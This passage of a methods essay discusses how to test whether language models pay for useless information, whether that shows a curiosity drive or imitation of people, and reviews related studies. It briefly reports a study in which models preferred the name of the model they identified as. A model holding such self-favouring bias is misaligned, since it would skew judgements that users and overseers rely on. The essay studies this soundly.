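Sampling each item more than once helps a little. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of passing a question is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the estimate by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Extra answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

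Miller also advises against lowering the model's *temperature* just to reduce noise. A lower temperature makes the model produce its most likely outputs more often. At a temperature of zero, a model with a 55% chance of buying would buy almost every time. The gradual curve would become a step, and the experimenter would be measuring a different behaviour.

### What the odds can separate

If the model pays 2 points at even odds, it may be paying to reduce uncertainty, to see good news, or because it is drawn to any card that mentions a result. These explanations predict different payments at other odds.

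Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning, about 0.47 bits at both 10% and 90%, and zero at 100%. In the table, the first kind of model pays 2 points per bit. The second pays 4 points times the chance of winning. The third is an equal mixture of those two, and the fourth pays 2 points for any card about the result. All payments are net of the control's price at the same odds.

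| Chance of winning | Entropy in bits | Pays to reduce uncertainty | Pays for good news | Pays for both | Pays for any card about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An experimenter who tested only even odds could not tell these four models apart. With the other odds, she can calculate two differences:

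effect of good news = payment at 90% − payment at 10%

effect of uncertainty = payment at 50% − average of the payments at 10% and 90%

The entropy is the same at 10% and 90%, so a model that pays only to reduce uncertainty has a good-news effect of zero and an uncertainty effect of about 1.1 points. A model that pays only for good news has a good-news effect of 3.2 points and an uncertainty effect of zero. For the mixed model, the two effects are 1.6 and 0.5 points. With 200 independent trials for each card at each price, the standard error of the uncertainty effect is roughly 0.4 points, so the test could detect an effect of 1.1 points but would probably miss one of 0.5.

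We would expect the mixed pattern from a model that behaves like the monkeys studied by Li and colleagues or the people tested by Goh and colleagues. Both groups responded to uncertainty and to the chance of good news.

The certain ticket is a check, because the card has nothing to reveal. People don't entirely pass it. In the experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, they paid 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards, but also 0.72 cents when the reward was certain. So about two-thirds of the larger payment may have had nothing to do with resolving uncertainty. The researchers suggest that some people wanted a visual cue or confirmation that the money was theirs. If a model gives up 2 points at even odds and 1.4 at 100%, we should interpret its choices just as cautiously.

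A payment that peaks at 50% and disappears at 100% could still come from an attraction to good news. If a signal's appeal equals the square of the chance of reward, as in one of the simulations by Daddaoua and colleagues, the informative card has an average appeal of *p* and the control has an appeal of *p*², where *p* is the chance of winning. The difference, *p* − *p*², is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 90%, and zero at 100%. A wish to reduce uncertainty would produce nearly the same pattern.

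The exact proportions might distinguish the two in principle, since at 10% entropy is 47% of its maximum and *p* − *p*² is 36% of its maximum. But the predicted payments would differ by only about 0.2 points, too little for this experiment to detect. Other measures of uncertainty are also reasonable. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues first used the standard deviation of the reward, which at 10% is 60% of its maximum. So it is safer to predict only that payments will be highest at 50%, lower and about equal at 10% and 90%, and close to zero at 100%.

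Tickets that can only lose points would provide a further test. Van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, gave people lotteries whose outcomes were either all gains or all losses. People were more curious about gains, but their curiosity rose with uncertainty about equally in both cases. In the version for models, a losing ticket might take 40 points off the total. A model that pays to reduce uncertainty should still pay most at even odds, although it can't win any points.

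### Three possible results

The experimenter might see any of the following buying rates at even odds. The third pair repeats the example worked out above.

| Result | Card | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in price | Informative | 62% | 61% | 63% | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| | Control | 50% | 51% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Falling but equal to the control | Informative | 66% | 56% | 51% | 34% | 15% | 2% |
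| | Control | 65% | 57% | 50% | 35% | 14% | 1% |
| Falling and above the control | Informative | 77% | 71% | 65% | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| | Control | 65% | 57% | 50% | 35% | 14% | 1% |

The experiment can't measure an indifference price for the model with flat buying rates. The model prefers the informative card, and more trials would probably confirm this. But because the price doesn't affect its choices, the experimenter has learned about as much as she would have from a free offer. If the rates stay flat when the price is in points but fall as the price in tokens rises, she can rely on the token version alone.

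If the rates fall as the price rises but match the control, the price affects the model's choices, and the model pays about 2 points to turn over a card. It pays this much whatever is on the card, perhaps because it tends to accept offers or to finish anything left open. The model may still value the result. With a standard error of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.65 points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could miss a smaller payment for information. The experimenter can report that any such payment is probably below 0.65 points.

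The experimenter can conclude that the model gives up something for the result itself only if its payment rate falls as the price rises but stays above the control rate. She can then use the odds to test whether it pays to reduce uncertainty, to see good news, or for some other reason. If the model also pays when the price is in tokens, its willingness to pay doesn't depend on how it habitually treats points. None of this establishes that the model has a drive to find things out.

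A single model may also give different results at different odds. If its rates are above the control when the chance of winning is 50% but equal to it when the chance is 100%, this is evidence for a wish to reduce uncertainty. If they are equally far above the control at all odds, the phrase "shows whether ticket 4471 won" is probably attracting the model.

### What to register in advance

Running a language model is cheap, so an experimenter can try dozens of prompts and keep the one that makes the model look curious. To guard against this, she should publish her plan before collecting the main data. Lin suggests registering the plan in two stages, first how to develop and check the prompts, then the final design once the prompts work.

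For this experiment, the plan should settle at least the following:

- the exact model version, temperature and dates of testing
- all 50 wordings, and how the software will read the replies
- the results on the price checks that count as a pass
- the main comparison, which could be whether the payment for information at even odds is above zero when the model pays in tokens
- the formula for the curve, and what to report if the slope is near zero or the switch is too sharp
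- when to stop collecting data

The last item matters because an experimenter who checks her results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look significant will often find an effect that isn't there. Lin recommends stopping at a planned level of precision instead. The experimenter might collect data until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, whatever the estimate is.

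The effects of uncertainty and good news would be secondary comparisons. Testing several effects makes a false positive more likely, so the experimenter should use a stricter standard. Lin mentions the Holm procedure as one option. With two tests, it requires the smaller *p*-value to be below 0.025. If that test passes, the other result is significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The experimenter should label anything else she notices in the data as exploratory, and disclose the prompts she tried and abandoned.

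She also needs a rule for misunderstandings. Van Lieshout and colleagues decided in advance to exclude people who believed they could influence the lottery. In their first experiment, two of 37 participants believed this despite being told repeatedly that they couldn't. With a model, she can also use the separate runs that check for hidden uses of the information to ask whether turning over the card affects the ticket.

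Van Lieshout and colleagues also excluded a participant who gave the same curiosity rating on every trial. Excluding a model that always declines the card would be a mistake, because its refusal to pay is the result. The experimenter can report that its indifference price is below the lowest price she tested.

### How to count refusals

Choosing B is a decision not to buy, but some runs will contain no decision. The model might object to gambling, give both letters, or start on the maths problem without replying to the offer. If the experimenter counts these runs as decisions not to buy, she may mistake an objection to lotteries for a lack of interest in the result. If she drops them without reporting them, she may hide a difference between the cards.

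Suppose that at a price of 4 points, 200 runs with each card turn out as follows:

| | Buys | Declines | No decision | Buying rate among decisions | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative card | 90 | 90 | 20 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Control | 70 | 128 | 2 | 35% | 35% | 36% |

The lowest rate comes from counting every run without a decision as a refusal to buy, and the highest from counting every one as a purchase. The difference between the cards could therefore be from 9 to 20 percentage points. A difference of 9 points is less than two standard errors, so the missing decisions alone could make a clear result uncertain.

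In human experiments the problem is usually small. Bennett and colleagues left missed responses out of their buying rates, but these responses made up less than 2% of trials. For models, You and colleagues required valid decisions in at least 99% of the trials in each condition. They counted a decision as valid only if the permitted replies had at least half of the next-token probability.

A model that reasons before it answers may not reach 99%. The experimenter should publish the number of missing decisions for each card, price and chance of winning, along with the raw replies so that others can reclassify them. If missing decisions are much more common with the informative card, she should find out why before interpreting the prices. The word "winning" may trigger an objection to gambling, in which case a sealed result from something other than a lottery would be better.

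## Whether payment tells a drive from imitation

Suppose a model passes every check. It gives up 2 points, beyond what it pays for the control, to see whether ticket 4471 won. It buys less often as the price rises, pays most at even odds and pays nothing when the ticket is certain to win. The argument that it has a drive to find things out goes like this:

1. The model gives something up to see the result.
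2. The result cannot improve any decision it still has to make.
3. What it gives up matters to it.
4. Anyone who gives up something that matters for information they can't use values that information for itself.
5. So the model values the information for itself.
6. It does so at different times, for different kinds of answer and at the expense of different goals, so it has a drive.

The experiment can support most of this. The control and the price checks can show that the model gives up something that matters in exchange for a result it can't use. Repeating the test with story endings and tool calls would show how widely the behaviour extends.

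The weak point is the general claim that paying for useless information means valuing it. If "valuing" just means that the model's choices favour the information, the claim is true almost by definition but adds nothing to the fact that the model pays. If it means that something in the model moves it to seek answers, which is what we wanted to know, payment is only evidence, and its strength depends on what else could lead to the same choice.

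If a monkey pays for information it cannot use, and experimenters have ruled out habit, confusion and the appeal of good news, little besides a drive for information could explain the payment. A language model that pays might instead be imitating the curious characters in its training text.

### The same purchase without a drive

People in a model's training text often spend money or break rules to find things out. They scratch lottery tickets, hire detectives and open letters they were told to leave alone. A model that imitates them, or imitates the inquisitive character that post-training may reward, would probably pay for the information too. Wang and colleagues favoured this kind of explanation for why models in their word game asked for the answers.

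Imitation would also explain why the model responds to the price and turns down the control, since curious people in stories refuse to pay an unreasonable price and have no interest in a blank card.

Some evidence suggests that training shapes how much curiosity a model expresses. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* compared models with people from many countries and found that the models expressed curiosity most like people in Western countries. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, narrowed the gap between models and people by up to half. We would expect both results if models copy the curiosity in their training data, though the models gave up nothing to express curiosity.

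A system that imitates people won't necessarily pay. Its training text also includes economics textbooks, descriptions of misers and a good deal of advice against paying for things one can't use, and post-training may favour a sensible character over an inquisitive one.

### How far a purchase should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from an observation that both accounts predict:

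new belief in a drive = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *m*)

Here *p* is the belief in a drive before the test, *d* is the probability of the observation if the model has a drive, and *m* is its probability if the model is imitating. Suppose for now that these are the only two possibilities, that *p* is 10%, and that a model would pay with probability 0.8 under a drive and 0.6 under imitation. If it pays, then:

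0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 13%

The probabilities in this table are invented. In this example, a careful experiment with thousands of runs moves the belief that the system has a drive by 3 percentage points. A pattern much less likely under imitation than under a drive would move it further, even if a drive often failed to produce that pattern.

| Observation | Probability under a drive | Probability under imitation | New belief, starting from 10% | New belief, starting from 50% |
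|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model pays | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 57% |
| It shows a distinctive pattern | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 83% |
| It doesn't show that pattern | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% | 36% |

Collecting more purchases doesn't solve the problem. If each of ten purchases counted as separate evidence, a 10% belief that the model has a drive would rise to 66%. But a model that copies a curious character on the first offer will probably do the same on the next nine. Extra runs make the price estimate more precise but add little evidence about why the model pays it. To find out why, the experimenter needs situations in which a drive and imitation would lead to different prices.

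### Paying while playing an incurious character

One such situation is a prompt that tells the model to play someone who never cares how things turn out. If the model was only playing a curious character, its payments should stop when the character changes. If it has a drive of its own, some of the payment might continue, just as an actor playing a bored man might still glance at a real letter addressed to the actor.

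The evidence suggests that a model's preferences mostly follow its character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, let two models choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in their internal activity that predicted the choices. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, adding this direction to the model's activity on the words of one task and subtracting it on the words of the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

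Gilg and colleagues found the direction using the ordinary assistant, but it also steered the model's choices under six assigned characters, including an evil one whose preferences ran slightly opposite to the assistant's. The characters seem to share some of the mechanism behind preferences, even though their preferences differ. The researchers also looked for preferences that stayed the same across characters and found no clear sign of any.

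The price a model will pay will probably fall when the prompt assigns it an incurious character. That would be only modest evidence against a drive, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a wish to obey the prompt could outweigh a real wish to see the card.

If a prompt didn't lower the price the model would pay, someone who thinks its curiosity is imitation could reply that the model copied it during training and that a prompt can't easily undo it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *More Than Just Style*. They fine-tuned four small models to prefer either logical or empathetic replies, then prompted them to adopt the opposite personality. In one task, the models chose between machines, some of which had fewer past payouts on record.

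| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | How often it chose the machine with fewer past results |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% |
| Original model, prompted to be logical | 78.6% |
| Fine-tuned to be empathetic | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned to be empathetic, prompted to be logical | 66.3% |

The prompt undid most of the training, but a gap of about 12 percentage points remained between the two prompted versions. Liu and colleagues stress this persistence, though the size of the prompt's effect is at least as striking. Researchers had trained the tendency into the model with examples, so if a model still pays for information it can't use after being prompted to be incurious, its willingness to pay could also come from training examples.

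The same study also found, less expectedly, that training for a general style of personality produced a large difference in how often the model asked questions. When recommending films, the empathetic version of Llama 3.2 3B asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, and the logical version did so in 5.9%.

A model still has a character after its character prompt is removed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they identified as. The paper treats a preference that appears without an assigned role as evidence against role-playing. That inference seems hasty for a post-trained model, which plays the assistant role by default.

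### Paying in tokens

Characters in novels give up money, time and sleep to find things out, but not tokens in a context window. An experimenter could convert both tokens and points into the accuracy a model loses by giving them up. If the model gave up as much accuracy in tokens as in points to see a result it could not use, it would be harder to claim that it was repeating trade-offs from human stories.

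A defender of imitation could reply that recent training text does discuss tokens and context windows, and that models practise working under token limits during post-training. They could also point out that the prompt states the model's percentage accuracy under each limit. This makes an unfamiliar penalty equivalent to losing exam marks, which people trade against other things in many stories.

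An experimenter could remove the percentages and let the model learn what the tokens are worth by solving practice problems under both limits in the same session. If its price in tokens still matched its price in points, the match would be more impressive, but it would also be harder to get because the model might misjudge the tokens' value.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it a game devised by Keeling and colleagues, in which a model can give up a point for a described pleasure. Gemma gave up the point 98% of the time when the prompt rated the pleasure from 1 to 10, but in only 1 of 400 runs when the prompt used words such as "mild" and "intense". A model that wanted the pleasure and understood both scales should have been willing to give up the point on either. Gemma seems to have reacted largely to the format of the offer.

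If a model paid a consistent price whether it was charged in points, tokens or tool calls, that would rule out this kind of narrow reaction. But the model could also have learned a general rule that curious people pay a moderate price in any currency, which would explain the pattern equally well.

### Whose uncertainty sets the price

Trivia questions can show whether a model is responding to its own ignorance because models and people know different things, whereas nobody knows the result of the sealed lottery. The prices below are invented and assume that seeing an unknown answer is worth 2 points.

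| Question | Typical person | Model | Price if the model wants to fill gaps in its own knowledge | Price if it copies what a typical person would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | Knows | Knows | 0 | 0 |
| The atomic number of hafnium | Doesn't know | Knows | 0 | 2 |
| The winner of a popular TV contest, decided after the model's training | Often knows | Doesn't know | 2 | 0 |
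| The result of a sealed draw | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | 2 | 2 |

With a few hundred questions, the experimenter could fit

price = constant + *a* × the model's uncertainty + *b* × a typical person's uncertainty

She would measure the model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary across separate runs, and people's uncertainty with a survey. A model that responds to its own ignorance should have a positive *a* and a *b* near zero. A large *b* would suggest that the model bases its payments on how mysterious a question sounds to people.

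*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) put models in the role of a travel assistant, inferred from their choices what they would pay for features of a trip, and compared the figures with published human values. It also tested how the models behaved when prompts assigned them personas. A travel assistant should match human preferences because it is choosing for a customer. But if the prices a model would pay for trivia answers matched what people don't know, that would be reason to suspect imitation.

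Models' reports about themselves resemble those of people, even for some tasks the models cannot do. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks, and asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for humans and at 0.39 with those for AI systems. For example, people thought that humans would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and that an AI wouldn't, but the models reported high motivation to do so.

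A defender of the imitation account could still accept a positive *a*. People in the training text pay to learn what they don't know, so a model might copy that rule and apply it to gaps in its own knowledge. Post-training also encourages models to look things up when they are unsure. But the defender would then have to give up the claim that the model copies particular human prices, and say instead that it detects its own uncertainty and pays to reduce it, whatever a person would do. That is a good part of what we mean by curiosity. I expect this test to be the most informative of the four.

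### Before and after post-training

An experimenter could also compare a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant developed from it. If the base model rarely buys the card but the assistant often does, post-training must have added the behaviour. If both buy it equally often, the behaviour probably came from the training text.

Unfortunately, a defender of imitation can accept either result. In one case the model copies people, and in the other it acts like the character its developer rewarded. Someone who believes in a drive can accept both too, since either stage might have created one. The comparison shows where the behaviour came from, which is worth knowing, but not what it is. (It's also awkward to run, because a base model given the offer may continue it as a short story or a list of further offers.)

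The comparison would be more useful if the experimenter created an imitator by fine-tuning. She could take a model that doesn't buy the card and train it on stories and conversations in which curious characters pay to find things out. She could then run all the tests on this known imitator to estimate how often imitation produces each pattern, instead of inventing a probability such as 0.1. If the imitator also paid according to its own uncertainty, that pattern would lose most of its value as evidence of a drive.

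### Can a copied habit be a drive?

Even the known imitator could fit our definition of a drive, because the definition doesn't depend on where a disposition came from. It would fit if, after fine-tuning, it paid in every currency to find things out, for every kind of answer, under most characters and at the expense of its other goals.

People also pick up interests by copying. A child may start watching birds because her father does, and still be getting up at dawn to watch them forty years later. Her interest is real even though it began as imitation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* makes a similar point about the practical effects of self-preference. If a model acts as though it prefers itself in most circumstances, the effects of that bias will probably remain even if the model is only playing a role.

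This reply seems right about a sufficiently broad disposition. If so, the tests may not need to separate a copied drive from an original one, which they can't do anyway. They can still distinguish a disposition that guides behaviour across many situations from a reaction to a familiar kind of prompt. The bird-watcher keeps going when it rains and nobody is looking, whereas a model that pays for lottery results only when the prompt resembles a story about a lottery has acquired a much narrower habit.

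### Do preferences move models to act?

A drive should also make a subject work for what it wants. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer. Their experiment went as follows:

1. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people or animals. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average.
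2. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won.
3. In each pair of prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third.
4. A panel of other models judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

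The writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, about what chance would give. When the models were told to make the greatest possible effort, their writing won 76.8% of the time. So the models could write better, and the judges could tell, but a preferred outcome didn't lead the models to do so.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the same kind of prompt did affect their writing when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work from a prompt with no promised outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, nor did a larger gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking.

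Nahum and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that motivation organises what models do. Their models rated their motivation for each task from 0 to 100 and, in separate sessions, chose between pairs of tasks, with each pair offered twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Reported motivation also correlated with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41) and with another model's assessment of the effort in it (0.31 to 0.44).

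These correlations could easily arise without motivation. The models gave high ratings to coding and low ones to jobs like counting to a billion, and they presumably also do better work when coding, so their motivation ratings may partly reflect how well they expect to do. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model is promised. The choices are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers stopped each model after it chose a task and before it did any work.

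Nahum and colleagues did add promises and discouragement to the same tasks, and the two studies' results mostly agree. A promised $1,000 raised models' reported motivation, but encouraging prompts had mixed effects on their work. Prompts that called the task pointless reliably made the work worse. In both studies, a prompt's wording could lower the quality of a model's work and a direct demand for effort could raise it, but a promised reward did not reliably improve it.

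A curiosity test that deducts points is open to the criticism that a model's choices between stated outcomes can be very orderly and still have no influence on how it works. A test that deducts tokens is less open to this criticism because the model needs tokens.

The experimenter could also borrow Zhou and Ackerman's method. She would promise to show the model a sealed result if its essay was good enough, promise it the uninformative card in another run, and have judges compare the essays. This would be a rough counterpart of the squeezing task that Goh and colleagues gave to people. If the model wrote better for the result than for the card, a drive would become noticeably more plausible. A failure to do so would be harder to interpret, since nobody has shown that any promised outcome reliably improves a model's writing.

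### Models that don't explore as people do

The case for imitation has so far assumed that models are good at copying curious people, but *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. The study compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions to attempt and guessed its recipe. Players received nothing extra for learning the recipes and didn't know a test would follow.

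People tried a range of potions, gradually learned the recipes and then rehearsed them in turn, but most of the models didn't. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find an easy recipe and brew it repeatedly, which gave them more successes than people during the game but much worse scores in the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, with nearly perfect scores in the test on those six potions. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 to act as human participants made little difference, and even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, was a poor match for people.

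If models simply did what curious people do, it should have been easy to see here. The result is therefore a reason to lower the probability that imitation would produce payment, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.3. But the models that kept brewing the same potion also showed little curiosity of their own, so the starting belief in a drive should fall too, say from 10% to 5%. With both changes, seeing a model pay raises that belief to about 12%, almost the same as with the original numbers.

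The models may also have treated making successful potions as the goal of the game, since training rewards success. Copying what people do turn by turn in an unfamiliar game is harder than copying a scene that appears in many stories. Tests that use a face-down card or a lottery ticket are closer to the familiar scene.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can change a model's internal activity to try to find out what produces its choices. Bianco and Shiller did this for the trade-off between points and described pain or pleasure. They took the difference between the model's activity on pain prompts and on pleasure prompts as a direction, and added it to the model's activity while the model was choosing between 2 points and 3.

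Pushing the model's activity towards pleasure or pain clearly influenced its choice at the most effective place the researchers tried. Without any push, its preference for 2 over 3 corresponded to a probability of about 78%. Pushing towards pleasure raised this to about 96%, and pushing towards pain lowered it to about 28%, but the researchers had to push hard. At another place they tested in detail, small pushes did almost nothing, and removing the direction altogether barely affected the choice.

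The model's representation of pain and pleasure has some influence on what it picks. This makes it less likely that the choice depends on something unrelated, such as the order of the options. Yet a learned script about pain would also have to work through some representation of pain, as Bianco and Shiller acknowledge. Finding such a representation therefore doesn't show whether the model has a drive or is imitating one.

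An experimenter studying curiosity might find a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts about unknown results from prompts about known ones, and show that adding it makes the model pay more. This would show that the model's purchases depend on whether it represents the result as unknown. That would be good evidence against a habit of accepting cards, but only weak evidence against a copied disposition to want answers.

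### Defining curiosity by learning

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would say that no pattern of payment can establish curiosity. They take their definition from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, and count a system built on a language model as curious if it does four things:

- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
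- It improves those predictions during the task, because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context.

A fifth condition, that the system chooses for itself what to investigate, applies to the more open-ended form of curiosity. The researchers describe the category as "computational, not behavioral". They argue that most current agents only vary what they generate, since the model's weights stay fixed while the agent works. Where outsiders can't inspect the relevant computation, the researchers conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is more careful than saying it's absent.

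This standard is useful because an experimenter can measure whether a model gets better at predicting its surroundings, so a model can't meet it through charming conversation. It also avoids the argument about copying, because a system that meets the conditions counts as curious wherever its habits came from. Engineers can use the same conditions to decide what to build.

Early curious programs sought out whatever surprised them, and could get stuck watching random noise, which is always surprising but can't be learned from. Later programs avoided this *noisy TV problem* by seeking progress in prediction instead of surprise. However, defining curiosity as seeking such progress fits badly with the experiments that made payment a sign of curiosity in the first place. The results of a fair lottery are random noise, because seeing one doesn't help anyone predict the next. By this definition,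 a monkey that gives up water to see a result a few seconds early isn't showing curiosity by doing so, which seems strange.

The requirement of lasting improvement is also doubtful. A person with severe amnesia may forget an answer within minutes but still badly want to hear it. An agent could meet the requirement by saving its conclusions in a file. The researchers concede that a model may improve its predictions within a session without any change to its weights, so fixed weights alone don't settle whether it is curious.

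Their standard works better as a guide to what a useful curious agent should do than as a definition of curiosity. But one of the behavioural tests they suggest for systems that outsiders can't inspect comes close to a payment test. In this test, the agent should prefer the more informative of several actions that are about equally useful for the task, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the internal signal that rewards learning. The second condition is harder to check because nobody knows whether an ordinary language model has such a signal.

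An experimenter could bring the two approaches closer by selling information that teaches the model something it still can't use. Suppose a machine produces winning tickets at an unknown rate, and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first. The model has locked its bet and will never bet on the machine again, but it can pay to see past results. The first result carries one bit of information, of which about 0.28 bits are about the machine's winning rate. After the model has seen five wins and five losses, the next result is just as uncertain and still carries one bit, but about 0.06 bits are about the rate.

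A model that only wants to see results should pay about the same for both, while one that wants to understand the machine should pay nearly five times as much for the first and lose interest as its predictions stop improving. Someone who thinks the model is imitating people could reply that people in stories also get bored with slot machines, but they would still need to explain why the model's interest fell in step with how much it had left to learn.
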